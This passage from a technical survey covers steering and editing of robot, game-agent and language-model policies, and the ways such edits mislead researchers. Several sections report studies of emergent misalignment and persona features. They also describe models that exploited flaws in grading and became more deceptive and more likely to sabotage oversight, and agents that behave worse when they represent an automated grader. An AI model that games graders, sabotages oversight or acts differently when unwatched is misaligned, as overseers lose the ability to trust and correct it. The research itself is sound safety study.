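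The robot repeated the recorded movements. In steps where the two tasks called for different actions, its action was closer to the recorded task in 99.6% of cases. The same test gave 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a physical arm, the copied activations made π0.5 perform the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random edits of equal size did so once in 48 attempts. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

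Grant and colleagues' injection experiment does not establish their conclusion that the policy has learned "motor programs" tied to fixed coordinates, which they say explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object slightly. They overwrote all the action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left the current scene almost no way to influence the movement. Playing back recorded activations so close to the output is nearly the same as playing back the recorded actions, so any policy would go to the old position. The next-action edits in Sokoban had the same weakness. Without the injected activations, the same physical robot went to the object's new position, so it did use the camera image.

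The edits to the backbone are more informative because the action expert still has to produce the movement. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time with the correct instruction and 6% with an empty one. Copying in the backbone's activations from a run with the correct instruction raised success with the empty instruction to 80%. Editing only the positions that normally hold the instruction also restored the missing goal in four of the five VLAs. Neither random edits nor edits from the wrong task did this. The backbone therefore seems to pass the choice of task to the action expert, which would make the backbone the better place to change what the robot tries to do.

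### Detecting failure without correcting it

Some researchers use a robot policy's features only to detect when something is going wrong. A feature only has to be predictive for this. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for three VLAs from SAE features they had named after states and decisions, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next".

At each step, the monitor records whether each named feature is active, how much of the time it has been active recently, and how often it has switched on and off. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for several frames. Since the score is a weighted sum, the monitor can also list the features that contributed most. For example, the feature for closing the gripper might be active while the one for being near the bowl is not, which suggests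 that the policy commanded the gripper to close too early.

The researchers tested the monitor on π0.5 in simulation, moving objects to make about 30% of attempts fail. The monitor detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A similar monitor that used all the activations detected 95% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful attempts. The two were practically equal across all possible thresholds, so the main advantage of named features is that a person can interpret them.

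Most of these alarms came after the failure had begun. For π0.5, the typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. With OpenVLA, only 7 to 21% of the alarms from the best version came before the failure. The monitor was still much faster than a simple rule that raises an alarm when an attempt takes unusually long. That rule responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began.

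The results on a physical robot were weaker. The main version of the monitor was not clearly better than chance on either of two tasks, perhaps because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little to detect. Another version caught 8 of 11 failures on one task with one false alarm. A language model also wrote short diagnoses from the monitor's records, but in simulation with OpenVLA it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

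Ahmed and colleagues did not try to prevent any of these failures. An alarm could trigger an edit, as the classifier does on the drones, but the features behind the alarm might not show which edit to make. In π0.5, for example, clamping a movement feature had the opposite effect from what its name suggested, so a correction based on that name could have pushed the arm the wrong way.

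## Steering language models that act or learn from reward

The robot policies that follow written instructions are first trained on text and images, and then learn to copy demonstrations. Many language models also start with text but then learn from reward. This makes them policy networks in the ordinary sense, although it is much harder to tell which of their features come from the reward.

### The next token as an action

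A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action. The next observation is the same text with the chosen token added, along with the output of any tool the model used, such as a search engine. At the end of the episode, a program or another model grades the result and returns a reward.

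The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(response) = π(a₁ | prompt) × π(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × …

Training changes the weights so that responses with a higher reward become more probable.

The CoinRun agent learned about buzzsaws by playing CoinRun, but a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, before it receives any reward. That text includes descriptions of goals, mistakes and villains, so a direction in the finished model may have formed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning could still have made the direction active more often or increased its influence on the output. To find out, a researcher would need to measure and edit the same direction in copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning.

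### From mazes to prompts

The idea of steering language models with difference vectors came directly from the maze work. After testing the cheese vector on only a few mazes, Turner conjectured that similar arithmetic could change a language model's values. He gave this a probability of 60%, lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% after better results. His team then tried the method on GPT-2, which was trained to predict text, without reinforcement learning.

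For language models, the matched inputs are two prompts, one with the property of interest and one without it. Two mazes can differ by a single piece of cheese, but a friendly prompt and a hostile one usually differ in several words, so their difference vector is likely to contain more that is unrelated to friendliness.

### Reward as text in the prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied a model that learned from reward without any change to its weights. They gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement-learning problems in its prompt, with the rewards written as text. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token, so reinforcement learning did not produce the features they edited.

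They looked for the temporal-difference error, or TD error, a quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to correct their estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return from taking action a in state s. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the error is

δ = r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose that going left has an estimate of 0.2. The agent goes left, receives no reward, and reaches a state where the best action has an estimate of 1.0. With γ = 0.9,

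δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.7

The move turned out better than estimated, so a learner that corrects a tenth of the error would raise its estimate from 0.2 to 0.27. If the estimate had already been 0.9, the error would have been zero.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again. Only the second choice could earn a reward. Llama played 30 episodes in each of 100 experiments, with random moves in the first seven. It did much better than chance and often found the best sequence, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not improve. A Q-learning model, which updates its estimates with TD errors, described Llama's choices somewhat better than a model that considered only immediate rewards.

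Demircan and colleagues then trained an SAE on the output of each of Llama's 80 layers. In layer 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. That accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked the best feature from many. Editing the feature gave better evidence. Before each choice, they set it to zero and replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Llama earned less reward, and its choices became less like those of a Q-learner.

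As a control, the researchers zeroed the feature least correlated with the TD error in the same layer. This did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Both edits used the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error cannot explain the difference. But a rarely active feature will also have a low correlation, and zeroing it changes almost nothing. A feature with similar activity but a different meaning would have been a stricter control.

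In another edit, Demircan and colleagues clamped the feature to −10, which weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and TD errors. Their SAE uses a ReLU, so its features normally can't be negative. The clamp therefore pushed the activations to values that no ordinary feature strength would produce, and some of the effect may be general damage to the model.

They found a closer match in a second task, where Llama had to predict the moves of 50 Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. Its predictions of the same moves got worse when the researchers replaced the true rewards with random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as repeating earlier moves. Four features from different layers each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Zeroing all four made the predictions significantly worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same layers made little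 difference.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of named places and predicted the next one. A model can also use TD errors to learn which places tend to come later, and one feature had a correlation of 0.60 with such an error. The best correlation with simple surprise at the next place was 0.18. Zeroing the feature lowered Llama's prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

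These edits show that Llama uses the features, but removing almost any information about outcomes would probably worsen performance. A more specific test would be to raise the feature just after a particular choice. If the feature works as a TD error, Llama should then make that choice more often. The study also covers only one language model, now an old one, with SAEs trained separately for each task. Demircan and colleagues called for replications with other models and more general SAEs.

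### Personas in rewarded and unrewarded models

Features related to a language model's character are closer to the goals that researchers looked for in game agents. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used reinforcement learning and steering, but ran the two kinds of experiment on different models.

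Wang and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning experiments on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on a "helpful-only" version without safety training. They rewarded some copies for insecure code or for incorrect advice about health, law or cars, and others for correct answers. The models rewarded for incorrect answers became increasingly misaligned, especially the helpful-only ones. These models also became less coherent, so the researchers used the latest checkpoint at which less than 5% of answers were incoherent.

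In their written reasoning, the models rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona". The reward was a single number per response and did not describe any such character. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on this reward may have used a representation the model already had.

The steering experiments used GPT-4o and copies of it that had become misaligned through supervised training on incorrect answers. This supervised training did not use rewards, though GPT-4o's original training may have. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, then compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the supervised training. They steered separately with each of the 1,000 features whose activity increased most, adding the feature's direction to the activations of every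 token.

They adjusted the steering strength for each feature to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%, and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the direction of one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

Steering with this feature had an effect in both directions, which is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o uses it, and steering worked in several fine-tuned copies. But subtracting a direction for toxic characters could reduce malicious answers whatever caused them. The results also don't show that the same feature controls the o3-mini models trained with reward. Those models' written reasoning makes this plausible, but showing it would require finding and editing a corresponding direction in o3-mini.

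Training on another 200 examples with good answers also fully suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, though these models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Two later studies support the idea that these features come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to compare four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data, again without studying the effect of reward. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to the features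 and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before fine-tuning makes a model misaligned, and compares each part of its causal test with a matched random edit. Finding the directions beforehand is an important improvement because a direction found only in the misaligned model may be a consequence of the training rather than something the training used. The same approach would suit models trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers could find a direction before applying the reward, then check whether removing it prevents the change in behaviour.

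### Astra's edit to a small model

Another way to steer a language model is to edit its weights, as Hilton and colleagues did with a CoinRun agent. In November 2026, MIT researchers published an example in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, designed the edit. They asked it to improve the mathematical performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. The edit used no reward. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, but the evidence on this edit does not show that such training caused the repetition.

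*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned repetition as a possible problem but did not include a fix. Astra confirmed the problem in Qwen's answers, generated short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction for looping, which was an ordinary difference vector. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that Astra could run Python and had up to 50 rounds of test runs on practice problems. Astra changed 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19, 0.016% of the total, so that these layers pushed against the looping direction.

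Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the results on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and a test of following instructions (IFEval):

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| With Astra's edit | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The last column shows the reason for most of the improvement. The original Qwen model rarely finished an answer, so its low scores are a poor measure of its ability in mathematics. The edit helped it finish answers but did not make it better at mathematics. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the best MATH-500 score was 7.7%, up from 6.8%.

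### Why a weight edit can be steering

Let a be the activations of the neurons in one layer, and let W be the matrix of weights that turns them into the layer's output, Wa. Choose an output direction v and a vector s with one entry for each neuron. Then change the weights to

W′ = W + vsᵀ

where vsᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ × sⱼ. The new output is

W′a = Wa + v(s · a)

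The first term is the original output, and the second adds the fixed direction v with a strength of s · a. This strength depends on the input because a does. Adding the same amount of v directly to the activations would give every later layer the same numbers.

Suppose that a layer has three neurons and a two-number output, with v = (−1, 0) and s = (0.5, 0, 1). For the activations a = (2, 1, 0), the strength is

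0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1

so the edit adds (−1, 0). For a = (0, 1, 3), the strength is 3 and the edit adds (−3, 0). The weights are the same for both inputs, but the push is three times as strong for the second.

The vector s therefore determines when the edit acts. Wang, Hsu and colleagues call it a "sensing vector" and improved on Astra's edit by training s while keeping the output direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real answers.

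They conclude that Astra used activation steering, not a new way of editing weights. The better argument for this is that Astra's edit used one fixed direction, which it had obtained from contrasting examples, much as researchers do. The algebra alone is not enough, because any change to a weight matrix is a sum of terms like vsᵀ, so ordinary training could also be described as steering with many directions at once.

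Other methods change weights without choosing a direction in activation space. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, an ICLR 2026 paper, fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. The difference is a direction in weight space that can be added to a model's weights or subtracted from them. The paper uses this direction to reduce sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but finding the direction requires two training runs.

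### Constant pushes and other shortcuts

If s picks out a neuron whose activation hardly changes between inputs, the edit adds nearly the same vector for every input. In the example above, the second neuron is 1 for both inputs, so s = (0, 2, 0) would add (−2, 0) in both cases. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports this effect in the same Qwen model. Syed used gradients to pick a small number of weights and trained only those, on the model's own correct answers. The changes were concentrated on the most nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as a weight edit confined to those channels.

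With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this training raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, depending on the number of weights trained. Training 1,398 weights at random positions reached only 16.3%, so the choice of weights mattered. With the original limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed measured 52.1% for Astra's edit and at most 46.7% for his own. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of his gave 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone, so the two edits evidently do not just duplicate each other.

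Barry reproduced the effect of Astra's edit while changing only an eighth as many weights. He chose the weights by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which took about a minute. He also reports that a steering vector has the same effect.

The MIT post drew wide attention partly because it suggested that Astra could understand networks by reading their weights. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) points out that the post combines different kinds of experiments. Astra used the raw weights of some tiny networks to identify what they had learned, but it repaired Qwen by writing Python programs. Fazl Barez, who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

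One of the other experiments is closer to the game agents because it edits a policy that acts in an environment and measures success at the task itself. According to Honnibal's summary, Astra repaired a stuck 172,000-weight policy for driving a simulated car by reading and changing the weights without Python. The reported success rate rose from 0% to 100%, though this was a repair to a single small network.

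### Agents that take many steps

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps, choosing actions and reading their results. Steering it raises the same difficulty as steering a robot, because changing an action also changes what the model reads next.

*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* examines a feature that represents whether a person or a program will judge the result. This feature matters especially for models trained by reinforcement learning, because a model that has learned from automated graders might behave differently when it represents one as present. The tests used an evaluation of agentic misalignment, which measures harmful behaviour by a model acting as an agent.

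*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports that steering towards an automated grader increased misalignment. The vector could have had this effect because it pointed towards automated grading or because it pointed away from human review, so the experiment also used a second vector for human grading. Steering towards human grading reduced misalignment with either vector, but steering away from it with the second vector did not increase misalignment. The increase therefore seems to come mainly from representing an automated grader. The results do not show that reinforcement learning created the direction, because pretraining text also contains plenty about tests and automatic marking.

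A change in misaligned behaviour is hard to interpret without the rate of task success, because an agent that fails early has fewer opportunities to do harm. Small drops in reliability accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes a usable tool call 99% of the time, it gets through 50 calls without an error in about 61% of attempts. If an edit lowers the rate to 97%, the share of error-free attempts falls to about 22%.

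Suppose an unedited agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and takes a harmful action in 20, while a steered agent completes 30 and takes a harmful action in 5. Steering has cut harmful runs by three quarters, but it has cut harmful runs per completed task by only a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. Similarly, the drone edit prevented most collisions but brought few additional drones to their goals. For a language-model agent, the most useful single figure would be the share of runs in which it completes the task without the harmful action, compared with the same share under a random edit of equal size.

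## How a successful edit can mislead

Editing a feature can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't normally use that feature, and can fail to change it even if the agent does. Most systematic research on these errors has used language models. The mathematical arguments should largely apply to game agents and robot policies too, but the error rates may differ.

### Association and the effect of an edit

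Researchers often choose SAE features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour, then edit those features to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this association does not generally determine the edit's effect.

Here is a small invented case. Two activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every input that the network normally receives, and the output equals both of them. At least three rules fit:

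output = h₁

output = h₂

output = 100h₁ − 99h₂

Raising h₁ alone by 1 raises the output by 1 under the first rule, by 0 under the second and by 100 under the third. More ordinary data would not distinguish the rules, because h₁ and h₂ never vary separately on ordinary inputs. The theorem generalises this to any edit that moves the activations in a direction ordinary inputs do not cover. The ordinary activations and outputs are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, so correlations, probe weights and other scores calculated from them cannot determine the edit's effect on their own. In the experiments, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions covered, although this was almost guaranteed because each group contained at most eleven prompts.

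A researcher who has the network itself can do better by calculating the gradient of the output, ∇F. For an edit Δ, the predicted effect is

average of Δ · ∇F

over the inputs. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and a linear probe's prediction has exactly three parts:

- The probe fits one slope across different inputs, while the gradient measures the network's sensitivity at each input.
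- The probe gives a feature credit for everything that normally varies with it, while the edit changes only that feature. If the true rule above is "output = h₂", a probe on h₁ predicts an effect of 1 and the edit has none.
- An ablation makes a larger change on inputs where the feature is more active, and the network may be more or less sensitive on those inputs. This part is zero when the edit adds a fixed vector.

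Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For features selected by one discovery method, the gradient's prediction was typically 2.8–4.6% as large as the probe's. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it covered only the last token, so it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

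The gradient was also better for choosing features. In 28 comparisons across the four models, ranking candidate features by gradient correctly identified the one with the largest steering effect on a task 16 times. Ranking by discovery score did so 3 times, and ranking by the size of the probe's weight did so once. The same calculation works for an action's score in a policy network, and it might have helped identify early the Sokoban probes that predicted moves well but rarely controlled them.

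### Opening a dormant pathway

A large measured effect can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes edits that work by activating a normally dormant part of the network.

Suppose that an agent turns left or right to reach a key. The activation h₁ is 1 if the key is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, but no later layer uses h₁. The activation h₂ is always 0 in ordinary play, though later layers would respond to it. The agent gets the key's side, r, through another route. Here r is also 1 for left and −1 for right, and the agent turns left if

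r + 2h₂ > 0

With the key on the right, (h₁, h₂) is (−1, 0). With the key on the left, it is (1, 0). Now patch from the left run into the right run, but only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The total becomes −1 + 2 = 1 and the agent turns left. The difference between the two runs came from h₁, and the effect on the turn came from h₂. The agent normally uses neither, so it would be wrong to conclude from this edit that v represents the key's side and that the agent uses it. Copying both activations from the left run gives (1, 0), and the agent still turns right. A patch that works along one direction but not for the whole layer is therefore a warning sign.

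Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, which it does partly by tracking which name came first. They used an optimiser to find the direction whose patching most favoured the wrong name. They did this in layer 8's feed-forward step, which earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that the average preference reversed:

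| What was patched | Feed-forward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the optimiser | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward step, editing one direction had far more effect than editing the whole set of activations, and most of that effect depended on a component of the direction that the next weights cancel out. Those weights map 3,072 activations to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the outputs.

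### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the optimisation method, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the phenomenon as a fact about how networks spread information over many activations, not as an illusion. They also note that the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift still matters, since three such components together could reverse the answer. The low rate is a good reason not to call the edit a success, but it does not explain why one direction had more effect than the whole layer.

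Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part is a bad test. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden activations (x, 0, x) and

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₃ carries x to the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject a correct answer.

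The 20% figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. When it is rescaled to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, it gives the full effect. But then the misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the test, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. Patching the whole layer would not expose the misleading direction either, since h₃ is in the same layer. The toy network is too small to settle the dispute, but in GPT-2 the test did separate the two locations.

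A third objection, which is easier to accept, is that in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. An optimiser can almost always find some direction that produces one chosen answer, so the test should use examples that weren't used to fit the direction, which for a game agent means new levels.

### How often do edits use hidden pathways?

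Even a simple difference vector can activate a dormant unit, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, one unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now puts the input in class A, entirely because of a unit that neither class normally activates. A similar edit can be harmless in one context and change the decision in another, so testing only a few situations may not reveal the problem.

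Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to measure how easily edits work through them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which edits had depended on them. When an optimiser searched for a direction that would switch a pronoun between "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was much lower in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B.

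Distrusting edits that take the activations far from their usual values did not identify the misleading successes. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance ranked them as closer to normal than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen did better by limiting later neurons to their normal ranges and checking how much of the edit's effect disappeared. But this check performed poorly in most models when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

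These pathways were artificial and designed to be easy to activate. In unmodified GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successful edits on the verb task did when the optimiser had to avoid the most obvious direction. That is suspicious, though Liu and Chen could not confirm that the model never uses the mechanism behind those edits. The low rates in the other models are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range. When pathways were planted, the same check caught 80–94% of that kind but at most 2.6% of those that kept neurons within range.

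### Backups that hide a real effect

The opposite error is to conclude that a feature is irrelevant because removing it changes little. The network may hold several copies of the same information. If a later layer uses the larger of two equal activations, removing either one has no effect, but removing both does. Copies like these may explain why removing the buzzsaw feature left the CoinRun agent only partly blind to buzzsaws.

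Self-repair is different because the backup is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues cite research by McGrath and others (2023) on large language models in which later components became active after the removal of another component. An invented example shows how far this can distort a measurement. Suppose that an action's score is a + b, where

b = max(0, 4 − a)

Normally a is 5, which keeps b at 0, and the score is 5. Setting a to zero raises b to 4, so the score drops only to 4. The drop of 1 suggests that a contributes only 1, although it contributed all 5 before the ablation.

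Removing both a and b reveals the full contribution, as does removing a while holding b at its normal value of 0. A researcher who doesn't know where the backup is can record which later activations rise after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those activations held at their normal values. This can fail because fixing one component may make another compensate.

The evidence for self-repair in this sense comes from language models. The CoinRun result fits either ordinary copies or a backup that switches on. Agents can also recover over time, because the network can recompute its original plan with each new observation. The Sokoban agent did this once the edits stopped. An edit that strongly affects one action may therefore have little effect on the whole episode.

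### Measuring the effect at several strengths

An edit that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong breaks the agent. Suppose that an agent earns a reward of 10 for finishing a level, and a researcher steers it to visit a particular room on the way. The strength is a multiple of the feature's highest normal value, and all the figures are invented:

| Strength | Visits the room | Average reward | Visits the room and finishes | Visits the room, random edit |
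|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.5 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 9.5 | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 9.3 | 42% | 11% |
| 2 | 80% | 8.8 | 71% | 14% |
| 4 | 92% | 4.0 | 36% | 30% |
| 8 | 55% | 0.3 | 1% | 50% |

A researcher who tried only a strength of 0.5 would reject a feature that works. One who counted only visits would choose 4, at which the agent usually fails the level, and one who measured only reward would conclude that steering only hurts performance. By the fourth column, 2 is the best of these strengths. Filling in that column requires recording both results in the same episodes, because averages of 92% visits and 40% completion don't show how many episodes had both. At a strength of 8, the random edit brings the agent to the room nearly as often as the feature edit does, so most of the effect at that strength is aimless wandering.

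The first row matters too, because an agent may visit the target by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in a small maze. Their agent could not have been seeking it, but still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the real goal.

In practice, edits often push features far beyond their normal values, as many did in the key-collecting agent. Grant, Han and colleagues note that some language-model experiments multiply features by up to 15. When Guo and colleagues steered at a scale set by each feature's highest observed activation, the gradient nearly always predicted the right direction of change. At five times that scale, its prediction was off by more than half for most features. So a feature can behave differently at high strength, even before the edit causes the kind of broad damage that strong edits caused in robot policies.

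### Would another training run give the same result?

Most experiments edit only one trained network, and a feature found there may be an accident of that network's random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents provide the best evidence on this from reinforcement learning, because a simplified maze cut training time from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, which made it easier to train multiple agents.

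The researchers also looked for differences rarer than the split between agents that relied on different colour channels. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes, and then offered each agent 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Nothing in ordinary training would have distinguished these two agents from the others.

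The colour channels explain only part of the agents' preferences. In a related experiment with 100 agents, preferences between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in preferences between a yellow gem and a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured only behaviour, so any difference in the agents' internal directions is an inference.

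Repeating an experiment on a few networks provides only limited evidence that an edit works reliably. An edit that works in five networks out of five might still fail in up to 45% of training runs, since an edit with that failure rate would work in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Rare outliers are even harder to find. If one agent in 500 is unusual, a sample of five will include no unusual agents 99% of the time. For a fair repetition, researchers also have to find the direction again in each network, because the same coordinates can represent something different after another training run.

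### Choosing between sparse autoencoders

SAEs add a second source of random variation, because they also depend on a training seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites research in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. It also cites a study in which random features matched trained SAEs on several standard tests, including one based on editing.

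Chanin examined the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used collection for language models. Two of them measure the effects of removing features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the features for one category, such as a profession, damages a classifier for that category more than it damages classifiers for other categories. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance with only male doctors, and checks whether removing the gender features reduces the bias.

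Both tests, TPP and SCR, failed badly. With 500 features removed, scores fell as the SAEs trained longer. In one common setting, repeated TPP scores for the same SAE had a standard deviation equal to 23% of their average. On artificial data with known features, SCR scored a perfect SAE lower than 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

The other tests were better but could rarely distinguish similar SAEs. Across four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures differed by more than the noise between training runs, and four of those seven measured only how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to steering, since even a near-perfect reconstruction can stop a policy from working, as it did with OpenVLA. The most reliable test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets to measure how well a classifier can identify properties from a few SAE features. It measures whether information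 is readable, which does not determine what an edit will do, as the theorem of Guo and colleagues implies.

Chanin used language models and artificial data, so the failure rates may differ for SAEs trained on agents. Researchers who study agents can also test SAEs more directly by running the agent with each SAE's edits and measuring the agent's behaviour and reward.

### Matching the checks to the claim

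Which checks are necessary depends on the claim. If the aim is only to control an agent, it may not matter that an edit uses a pathway that is normally inactive, as long as the edit works in every situation where the agent will run. The pathway matters a great deal if the claim is that the agent normally uses the feature. Checking the gradient takes the least compute, with one extra calculation per input, and training more networks usually takes the most.

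| Error | Check that can catch it | Source of the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature accompanies the behaviour but has little effect on it | Predict the effect from the gradient, then make the edit | Language models, with similar results in Sokoban |
| The edit opens a dormant pathway | Patch the whole layer too, and look for later units that are active only under the edit | Language models |
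| Almost any edit of that size would work | Use several random directions and other active features at equal strength | Game agents, robot policies and language models |
| Copies or backups hide the effect of an ablation | Remove likely copies together, and record what becomes active afterwards | Language models for self-repair, CoinRun for incomplete removal |
| The edit is too weak or damages the agent | Test several strengths, and report the target behaviour and the reward from the same episodes | Game agents, robot policies and language models |
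| The direction or strength suits only the examples used to choose it | Fix both, then test on new levels or prompts | Language models |
| The result is peculiar to one network | Repeat the whole search and edit on several training runs | Maze agents |
| An SAE's score reflects noise | Train several SAEs with different seeds and compare the effects of their edits | Language models and artificial data |
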